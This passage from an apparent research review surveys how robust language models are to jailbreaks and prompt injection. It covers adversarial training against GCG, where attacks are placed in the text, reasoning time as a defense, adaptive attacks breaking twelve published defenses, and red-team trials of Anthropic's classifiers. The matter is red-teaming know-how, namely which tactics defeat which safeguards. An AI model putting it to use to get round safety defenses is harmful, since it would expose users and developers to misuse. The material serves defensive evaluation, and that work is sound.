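Each best-of-N forecast covers one attack on one model. Other studies fit curves across families of models to see how robustness changes with model size, the amount of safety training, or how long the model reasons before answering. Several also ran a second or third attack on the same models, so their data show how much the curves change with the attack.

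### Training models against GCG

Howe and colleagues mostly studied classifiers. They took Pythia, a family of ten open language models, and the newer Qwen2.5 family, and trained each model to sort texts into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it makes the model mislabel a text it had previously labelled correctly. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and even the smallest did the easier tasks well, which allowed a fair comparison across the whole range.

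Before any training against attacks, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG, a white-box suffix search, fooled the smallest Pythia model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference in a task that compared the lengths of two words.

The team then used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. In each round, they ran GCG against the current version of the model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack from 8 search steps to 64 as training went on. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.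 The models also resisted GCG with 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that smaller models reached the same level with less compute overall.

These curves are smooth, and they hold up when the attacker spends more on the same attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write out what adversarial training optimizes, and their formula shows where the protection might end. The developer looks for the model f that minimizes

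average over inputs x of [ the largest loss(f(t(x)), y) for any t in T ]

Here y is the right answer for x, the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and T is the set of changes an attacker might make to the input. The developer has to choose T in advance. In Howe and colleagues' main experiments, T amounted to adding ten tokens at the end of the text. The formula covers only the changes in T, so any resistance to other changes is a side effect that researchers have to measure separately.

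### Moving the attack within the text

Howe and colleagues did so by attacking their trained models in ways that the training had not covered.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | How far protection carried over |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | Well, at every size |
| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through | Mostly in larger models, slowly or only up to a point in smaller ones |
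| GCG at the end | GCG at the front | Not reliably at any size |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Somewhat in small models, less in large ones |

BEAST also adds a suffix but builds it one token at a time, without using the target's parameters. It is weaker than GCG, and the team ran it at lower settings than its inventors had used for jailbreaks. The good result against BEAST is therefore evidence that training on a strong attack protects against a similar but weaker one.

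Protection carried over much less well from a weak attack to a strong one. Training on random-token attacks lowered GCG's success rate on the small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models use simple rules to spot an attack, so seeing many prompts with strange endings is enough to help them. Larger models may already have learned such rules and need harder examples to improve.

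The results for position are the most awkward for a forecaster. When GCG adds its text at the front instead of the end, the search method, the number of added tokens and the access to the model all stay the same, so by the usual definition this is not a new attack class. Yet an evaluator who had tested only suffixes would have seen the success rate fall below 5% at every model size, and could not have told from the curve that the same search would still work from another position. *Beyond Suffixes* later found that position matters for jailbreaks of chat models too.

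The result for the front position is tentative, partly because testing it was expensive and the team trained and attacked each model only once. Most of their other results come from at least three training runs. The task also matters. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model coped with a change of position on spam, but it failed on the harder task of judging which of two conversations was more harmless.

Howe and colleagues read these transfers in a way that is more encouraging for defenders, suggesting that resistance to unfamiliar attacks may also grow with model size. Moving the attack slightly defeated the small models but not the large ones, and moving it to the front defeated them all. Resisting the attack at the front may take a larger model than any they trained. Their data cannot confirm this, since no model in the study did so.

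### What more defense spending buys

The same experiments allowed Howe and colleagues to compare what the two sides spend. For each model, they estimated the compute A that an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input, and plotted it against the compute D that the developer had spent on adversarial training. A straight line on logarithmic axes corresponds to

A = c × Dˢ

If the slope s were 1, doubling the training compute would double the compute an attacker needs. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains an advantage if both sides double their compute. The slope was even lower when the attack or its position changed.

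Small differences in the slope greatly change how much the developer must spend on defense. To make the attacker spend ten times as much, the developer has to multiply its own spending by 10^(1/s), where s is the slope. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, that factor is 100. If a different attack lowers the slope to 0.25, the factor is 10,000. A developer who used the GCG curve to set a training budget would then spend far too little, even though the training partly carries over to the new attack.

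The team projects that defense may eventually take fewer resources than attack if larger models keep shifting the balance toward defense, but this projection also depends on the attack they used to draw the curves.

### Model size under three attacks

Results on classifiers do not show whether the choice of attack matters as much for chat models. In their one test of harmful requests, Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 chat models resisted GCG steadily better as model size increased, which they attributed to safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues later tested three sizes from the same family with three attacks, so their results can show whether the trend is specific to GCG.

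They compare attacks with what they call risk-compute curves. The tester runs an attack on each of 200 harmful requests for up to ten steps, stopping early on any request that the model answers. After each step, the tester records the share of requests broken so far (the risk) and the average number of arithmetic operations spent per request. Plotting risk against average operations gives the curve. The operation count includes the target model, any second model that helps write the attack, and the judge. Processing a text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, and the additional calculations that a white-box search needs to find promising changes take about twice as many.

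The compute at which the risk reaches 50% can summarize the curve in a single number. If the risk doesn't reach 50% within ten steps, the paper records this value as infinite.

The three attacks were GCG, the set of ready-made disguises (templates), and PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The table gives the compute needed for 50% risk, in trillions of operations, and the attack success rate (ASR) after ten steps.

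| Target | GCG compute | GCG ASR | PAIR compute | PAIR ASR | Template compute | Template ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 16 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 34 | 97% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 39 | 97% | 23 | 94% |

Judged by GCG alone, these models became much safer as they grew. The attacker's cost rose 20-fold and the success rate fell by 26 points. With the templates, the cost rose only 2.8-fold and the success rate fell by 5 points, and PAIR did about as well against the largest model as against the smallest. The templates were also the cheapest attack at every size, so an attacker who cared about cost would have had little reason to use GCG.

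The difference in compute partly comes from how the paper counts operations. Each GCG step runs the target on 128 candidate texts, so a step takes roughly 15 times as much compute on a target 15 times as large, even if the larger target is no harder to break. Extra resistance therefore accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. The template attack's compute, however, includes a judge with eight billion parameters, which stays the same size whatever the target. Success rates after ten steps don't depend on how operations are counted, and they show the same pattern less strongly.

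Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that its developers had given extra safety training by reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

The extra training used adversarial requests in ordinary language. Afterwards, the attack success rate fell by 23 points for PAIR, which generates requests of that kind, but nearly doubled for GCG, whose suffixes look like gibberish. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data and the attack. A mismatch can explain why the training failed to help against GCG, but not why the model became so much easier to break with it.

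It is hard to tell from these figures whether the extra training made the model safer overall. The best single attack succeeded on 98% of requests before the training and 83% after it. But at least one of the three attacks could have succeeded on anywhere from 83% to 100% of requests to the retrained model.

Even within a single attack, which of the two models is more robust can depend on how long the attack runs. Under PAIR, the original model was more robust early on, but the retrained one was more robust later. Anyone who stopped testing after a few steps would have chosen the original model, which was less robust against a persistent attacker.

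The study may understate the danger because it stopped at ten steps and used no attack adapted to a particular defense. But it may overstate the danger from templates, because its largest target had only eight billion parameters and today's leading models resist well-known templates far better than the models it tested.

### A capability gap as the horizontal axis

An attacker's skill may matter more than its computing budget. Panfilov and colleagues fit their curve to the capability gap between attacker and target. Their paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs in its first version (2025). The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 covers more than 600, with four attacks that imitate human testers. They worry that people may lose the ability to test models more capable than themselves.

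Their line has the form

ln(ASR ÷ (1 − ASR)) = k × (a − t) + b

where a and t are the attacker's and target's benchmark scores converted to log-odds. A score of p becomes ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The median slope k is 1.73, so each unit by which the target pulls ahead divides the odds of success by about 5.6.

In the forecast for a human attacker, human performance on the benchmark is 0.898, and the target is a future model that scores 0.95.

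- The attacker's score becomes ln(0.898 ÷ 0.102) ≈ 2.18.
- The target's score becomes ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.94.
- The gap is −0.77, and multiplying it by 1.73 gives −1.33.
- Adding an intercept b of −0.79 gives −2.12, which corresponds to an ASR of about 11%.

The sign of the intercept is uncertain, though. The appendix adds b, as in the formula above, but most of the intercepts it lists for individual targets are positive, and a figure in the first version subtracts b. The median intercept is therefore probably +0.79, which would raise the forecast from 11% to about 37% and the success rate between equally capable models from 31% to about 69%.

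Now suppose that someone invents an attack that adds 2 to the log-odds, with everything else unchanged.

| Case | b = −0.79 | b = +0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and target equally capable | 31% | 69% |
| Human attacker, target at 0.95 | 11% | 37% |
| The same, with the new attack | 47% | 81% |

With either sign, the forecast for the old attacks did not help predict the success rate of the new one. The target's benchmark score would have to rise from 0.95 to about 0.984 to bring the success rate back down to its earlier level.

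An increase of 2 in the log-odds is hypothetical, but new attacks have produced larger ones. CAISI's new prompt injections raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%, an increase of about 3.5 in the log-odds. On Claude 2.0, many-shot prompting succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best earlier black-box attack, an increase of about 3.1.

Nor can a forecaster correct the old line by adding a constant. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attacks both shift the curve and make it steeper. If a new attack raises the intercept by 2 and the slope by 0.5, the log-odds change by

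2 + 0.5 × (a − t)

At the gap of −0.77 in the example, the new attack adds about 1.6. At a gap of −4 it adds nothing, and beyond that it does worse than the old attacks. A steeper curve therefore helps the defender once the target is far enough ahead, but makes a target that lags behind its attackers even more vulnerable. In this example, strong targets still eventually beat weak attackers who use the new attack, but they have to be further ahead to do so.

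The paper's condition that current methods remain representative excludes cases like the invented attack. A separate problem is that using the score of 0.898 treats a person as equivalent to a model with the same benchmark result running the same four attacks. A knowledge test does not measure skill at inventing attacks, and the models in the study were copying techniques that people had developed.

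The forecast is also sensitive to small differences near the top of the benchmark. If the target scores 0.97 instead of 0.95, the 11% forecast falls to about 5% and the 37% forecast to about 19%. A two-point difference is weak evidence for roughly halving a forecast, especially if some of the benchmark's answers are wrong or appeared in the target's training data.

### More time to reason

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tried a defense that, unlike adversarial training, does not need examples of the attack. They let two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computation to think before answering. They did not train the models on the attacks in the study or tell them what kind of attack to expect, so in principle the benefit could extend to attacks outside any set T a developer might have chosen.

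Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled, and the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained injected instructions. The attacks included many-shot prompts, successive attempts written by a second model, and a white-box search that altered the model's internal representation of the text.

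In most of these combinations, the attack success rate fell as the model reasoned for longer, often approaching zero. This is better evidence of transfer than anything in the adversarial-training experiments, because longer reasoning alone helped against most of the attacks, which belong to quite different classes. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates no longer matter much.

In a few settings, attack success first rose with more reasoning, then fell. The paper suggests that a model needs some minimum amount of computation before it can follow what the attacker wants, much as it needs some ability to read a coded request.

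The main exception was requests for harmful help, where the rules are less clear. The attacking model often worded these requests so that answering them would not clearly break the policy, and its success rate did not fall with more reasoning. Human judges also disagreed about many of these answers, so some of the successes may reflect unclear rules rather than a failure to apply them.

Zaremba and colleagues are explicit about how much of the problem they address. They list four things that a robust model needs:

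1. It can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data.
2. Its developer has written rules that say what it may and may not do.
3. It knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to unfamiliar cases.

More reasoning helps with the last of these, and the paper makes no claim about the others. For example, a prompt injection that the model mistakes for its user's instructions exploits the first, and thinking longer about how to follow those instructions would not help.

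Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. The same paper tested an attack meant to make the model reason less, and discussed another that might lead it to waste effort. Either would undermine the curve. The horizontal axis shows how much the model reasons, so a developer who relies on the low attack success rate at its right-hand end is assuming that the attacker cannot reduce that reasoning. Rivasseau's coded requests in 2026 depended on a related change, because they worked on models that had to answer without reasoning.

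Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, can also become more robust when they reason for longer. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step of reasoning has an independent 0.1% chance of containing something the attacker wants. The chance that at least one step does is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000, even if the final answer is a complete refusal. Many open models show their full reasoning to anyone who runs them. For a hosted model, whether the curve rises or falls could depend on whether the developer hides the reasoning, which is unrelated to how the model was attacked in the original tests.

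*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data, so it may help less against unfamiliar attacks. In the paper's experiments, extra reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust and little to models that started with little robustness. Differences in model size did not account for this pattern.

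This seems to conflict with the OpenAI results, which show reasoning helping even on inputs far from the training data. Both can be right if the benefit shrinks with distance without disappearing, and if the o1 models' existing safety training had already given them enough to build on. But if the benefit does shrink, a curve measured on familiar attacks will overstate how much reasoning helps against a new class. The paper's suggested remedy is light training on attacked data, which increases the benefit of reasoning but requires the developer to know the attack, so the developer again faces the problem of choosing T.

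### Where the curves are reliable

Fitted curves can still be useful for comparing models, despite their weak record on new attacks. To make the comparison fair, Howe and colleagues count an attack as successful only on texts that the model got right beforehand, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes do not look like a lack of robustness. They also express the attacker's compute as a fraction of the compute used to train each model, because one search step takes far more compute against a large model than against a small one. A single success rate at a fixed number of steps would hide both problems.

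Curves can also reveal a weakness that a single score hides. A model that resists the best current attack at today's budgets may fail when someone runs the same attack for longer, and Howe and colleagues warn against treating such resistance as a guarantee of future safety. A developer can see that danger in the curve's slope before an attacker pays for the longer run. The trained models passed a check of this kind with 128-step GCG, holding up against twice the search effort they had faced in training.

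The results are fairly stable when the harmful requests change. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated their experiments on a second benchmark with 100 different requests, and the models ranked in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.91 on every measure. There are still differences between categories of harm that don't show up in the averages. For the model with extra safety training, the effort needed to reach 50% risk with templates varied about fivefold across categories and was much lower for cybercrime than for harassment.

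Some rankings also stay the same when the attack changes. The templates had shown that the last two of Tulu 3's four training stages weakened the eight-billion-parameter model, and the stages rank in the same order under GCG and PAIR. GCG's success rates over the four stages were 100%, 31%, 52% and 54%, and PAIR's were 100%, 42%, 75% and 79%. A developer could have learned from any one of the three attacks that the later training had weakened the model.

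For Qwen3-4B, however, GCG and PAIR gave conflicting results on whether the extra safety training had helped. An evaluator with the curve for only one attack could not have known which of these situations applied. Running the other attacks would have settled this with little compute. On a single graphics processor, one run of templates or PAIR over 200 requests took half an hour to an hour, and one run of GCG took three to ten hours.

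## Twelve published defenses retested with adaptive attacks

Scaling studies run the same few attacks on every model. An attacker targeting a particular defense can instead study how it works and keep changing the attack until it succeeds. Researchers who test defenses this way have usually found them much weaker than their inventors reported, first in image recognition and later in language models.

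### Image defenses that failed when retested

A white-box attack on an image classifier follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless, for example by altering the image at random before classifying it. Attacks that followed the gradient then failed, although images that would fool the classifier still existed. The team found ways to recover a usable gradient. They broke six of the seven defenses completely, reducing accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and broke the other partly, reducing its accuracy to 55%. Adversarial training, which did not interfere with the gradient, kept 47% accuracy, and the attacks did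 not contradict its inventors' claims.

By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether those tests were good enough. They retested 13 defenses from leading conferences and broke them all, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model with no defense. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported results for every defense on their original list.

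Athalye and colleagues needed new techniques to break defenses in 2018, but two years later Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses with well-known tools. The inventors of those defenses had often tested them with an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the inventors had, because a complicated defense often depended on one or two parts that they could target directly. No single attack would have broken all 13. The team concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, which looks less certain now that agents write attack algorithms.

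### Why a fixed suite still works for images

In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020) automated part of this testing in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. They applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but one case they measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

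Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around the suite. Its main threat model is exact. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker may add any change δ that satisfies

|δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i

An image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly for every permitted δ. No attack can try them all, so accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, just as suite ASR is a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate.

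This upper bound appears to be tight. For the top three models on an early version of the leaderboard, the best known attack lowered accuracy by at most another 0.06 percentage points. That attack combined AutoAttack with a similar method, so this was not a very independent check.

To stay reliable, the leaderboard also excludes defenses that AutoAttack tests poorly, including those with no useful gradient and those that behave randomly. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

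This robustness applies only to small changes in pixel values. The threat model does not cover rotating an image or shifting its colors, and Athalye and colleagues noted that training on one kind of distortion gives limited protection against others. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly states that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but that its protection "does not transfer across threat models".

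Jailbreaks and prompt injections have no obvious counterpart to the 8/255 limit. An attacker can write anything that fits in the context window, and two texts with no words in common can have the same effect. A fixed suite of text attacks therefore covers only a small, poorly defined part of what the threat model allows.

### Twelve language-model defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that researchers were testing language-model defenses less rigorously than they had tested image defenses a decade earlier. Most papers used a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a generic search such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. The team retested 12 defenses. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

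The defenses worked in four ways. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a separate detector before or after the model, and some relied on a check meant to be secret from the attacker. The team could attack them with four kinds of search: gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search (in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts), and a contest with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, they chose the methods they thought most likely to succeed.

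The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Two other defenses change the prompt: Spotlighting marks off untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

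These figures depend on the model behind the defense. The next table gives attack success rates (ASR) for one standard fixed attack and the evolutionary search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and travel tasks.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
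| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so every defense tested on that model would have scored perfectly. The search shows that the model was vulnerable and that some defenses helped much more than others. Spotlighting, for example, lowered the success rate from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini but had no measurable effect on Gemini.

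PIGuard, a detector, had the lowest attack success rate on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such detectors would stay as robust if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

Human contestants did better than the search. On 29 combinations of defense and model that both had attacked, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares the combined results of hundreds of people with a single run of the search per combination. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most submissions still failed. In the published results for GPT-5 Mini, no challenge had a success rate above 1.4% per submission, with or without a defense, so an average over submissions would have made the model look nearly safe.

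The team left out one family of defenses, in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text. The attacks would have failed by design in most of the test cases, because nothing in that text can change the plan. Like the image leaderboard, these defenses gain reliability by narrowing the problem. They only suit tasks where the agent does not need to change its plan based on what it reads.

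### Known methods, tuned to each defense

Nasr and colleagues say that existing ideas were enough when someone applied them carefully to each defense, and they did not set out to invent a new kind of attack. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same five years earlier. The jump from 2% to 96% therefore came from adaptation and effort rather than a new attack class, much as GCG had succeeded by improving on older searches.

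An adaptive attacker can know how the defense works, learn from failed attempts, and make more attempts. The results for MELON isolate the effect of knowing how the defense works. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the two runs. With Llama 3.3 as the model, the search reached a 76% attack success rate without knowledge of this mechanism and 95% with full knowledge of it.

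It is harder to tell how much the attacker gained from learning and how much from repeated attempts, because the evolutionary search could query the model up to 800 times per case while the fixed attack used a single template. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested this more directly, with four defenses on two models. Attack success rates rose by 8 to 40 percentage points once the attacker could try again. On one of the models, Qwen, most of the rise remained even when the attacker never saw the model's responses, so trying again helped more there than learning from failed attempts.

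Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented in 2026, gave attacking models 15 rounds in each of 21 agent scenarios. The attacker could see earlier responses, while the defending model met each attempt as a new conversation. The first attempt succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, and after 15 rounds the success rate was 8.3% to 19.0%. If every round had an independent 1% chance, 15 rounds would give

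1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

so the rise alone does not prove that the attackers learned anything. For a defender this makes little practical difference, because a test limited to the first attempt would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks either way.

Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. The defending models had different weak points. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed at similar rates overall, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario Opus failed 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%.

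### Retests in 2026

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, repeated the comparison on smaller models with seven of the same twelve defenses. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defenses that had low rates under fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

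The true gap may be smaller. The team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, picked from cases where the model was vulnerable. On Llama 3.1 the gap was 11.5 points instead of 20.1.

He and colleagues also tried training a model on attacks generated by an adaptive attacker. The success rate of one family of attacks not included in the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The attacker had found two kinds of wording that worked and kept producing variations on them, so the model learned to resist little else. The team's own defense rewards the attacker for variety and trains the model to check each action against the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. This is better evidence than a low score on fixed attacks, but rates based on 40 cases are imprecise. Two successes in 40 would be compatible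 with a true rate of up to about 17%.

The gap depends on the attacker as well as the defense. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates prompt injections adapted to each defense, raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same detector with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Different models and tasks account for some of the difference, but the 4.6% may also reflect a weaker search. Against some weak defenses, the adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* did worse than the fixed one. Evaluators should therefore keep fixed attacks in the suite and count a case as broken if either a fixed or an adaptive attack succeeds.

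Adaptive attacks can have a high average success rate even when adaptation adds little. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used deceptive pop-ups to attack web-browsing agents. Their adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but most of the defenses had already failed at least 87% of the time against fixed pop-ups. The clear exception was SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots. On agents that also read the page's code, adaptation raised the success rate against SnapGuard from 15.9% to 80.6%, with at most ten trial runs per page.

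Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their attack pages, which cut the attack success rate to 0%. But it also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. The 0% appears to come from tests on the fixed attack pages, not from a new round of adaptive attacks, so it has the same weakness as the results they set out to correct.

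### When an attack run fails

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) train a model to behave as if the injected text were not there. On the open model Gemma, this cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried a published adaptive attack that uses reinforcement learning. For most combinations of model and defense, its reward stayed at exactly zero throughout, so it could not learn which attempts were better. They left these runs out of their results, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claimed robustness only against fixed attacks.

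They were right, because a failure is informative only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a weak defense. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a defense is equally likely to be robust or breakable, and that the search breaks a breakable defense with probability d. After a failed run, the probability that the defense is robust is

1 ÷ (2 − d)

A failed search raises the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 91% if d is 90%, but only to 53% if d is 10%, and not at all if d is zero. A search that never receives a reward amounts to guessing, so its d is probably close to zero.

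In their evolutionary search, Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by having a second model grade each failed attempt, so the search could build on near misses. In their attack on a defense called Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores stayed low at first and then jumped midway through training. If the team had stopped early, it could have wrongly reported the defense as robust.

Evaluators can estimate d by running the search on a target they know is vulnerable, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2023 with test cases whose solutions they already knew. Athalye and colleagues list other checks for image attacks. An attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed, and a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one. If either check fails, the search is faulty.

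The robustness of the method in *RAISED* to adaptive attacks therefore remains unknown. Its score of 1.0% under fixed attacks offers little reassurance, because SecAlign++, the training method from the MetaSecAlign paper, scored 1.1% in the same test, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken MetaSecAlign with an adaptive search. Dhouib and colleagues could have changed the attack to give it a more informative reward, but considered that outside the scope of their work.

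### Whether large budgets exaggerate the risk

Critics can object that few real attackers have the time, computing power and inside knowledge that these tests assume. Image researchers had a similar argument years earlier, when *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) called AutoAttack's default setting "unrealistically strong" because it changes images so much that even a simple detector catches nearly all of them. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors. An attacker who expects a detector can tune the attack to evade it, as Carlini and Wagner did against ten detection methods in 2017.

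Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defense and not the limits of one attacker. A defense may still rely on limits to the attacker's computing power, as encryption does, but breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues do not count a defense as secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

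Their data also weaken the objection, because the attacks often needed few queries. When the evolutionary search succeeded, its first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The objection is stronger when applied to what attackers can see. The search against detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker might not get. Someone who hides instructions in an email may have one chance and never learn what happened. A developer who can limit attempts and hide feedback has good reason to test under those limits, if the threat model states them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

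An attacker can get around query limits by tuning an attack on a different model. Zhang and colleagues tuned pages against one open model, then used them unchanged on two others behind the same defenses. Average success rates were between 84% and 95%. The attacker needed a copy of the defense for the tuning, so keeping the defense private might have protected those agents better than limiting queries.

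## Deployed safeguards that withstood thousands of hours of testing

Most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke came from research papers. A company that hosts its own model can add safeguards around it, pay outsiders to attack them, and record how long they hold. Anthropic has published the most detailed record of such testing.

### Models that screen requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate language models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier reads the user's request and can block it. After each token Claude writes, a second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

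The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write example requests and answers. The team then translates, rephrases and disguises these in the style of known jailbreaks to make training data. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

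The team tested the classifiers on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A beginner would need correct answers to a long series of such questions to build such a weapon, so the main worry is a universal jailbreak, which would get nearly all the answers. Suppose an attacker without one has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly the rate the best tester achieved in the team's first trial. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through ten of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

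The first prototype was too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 86% to 4.4%. Those prompts were static, so the trials with human attackers are better evidence.

### One success in 3,700 hours

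In the first trial, 183 active participants attacked the prototype over two months, for up to $15,000 per report. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

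A public demo followed in February 2025, in which participants tried to get a less strict version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

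To turn such a record into a rate, suppose that successes arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of exactly k successes in T hours is then

e^(−λT) × (λT)ᵏ ÷ k!

With one success, the 95% interval for the expected number of successes, λT, runs from 0.0253 to 5.57. If λT were below this range, even one success would have been very unlikely, and if it were above, seeing no more than one would have been very unlikely. Over 3,700 hours, this interval corresponds to a rate between one success per 146,000 hours and one per 660 hours.

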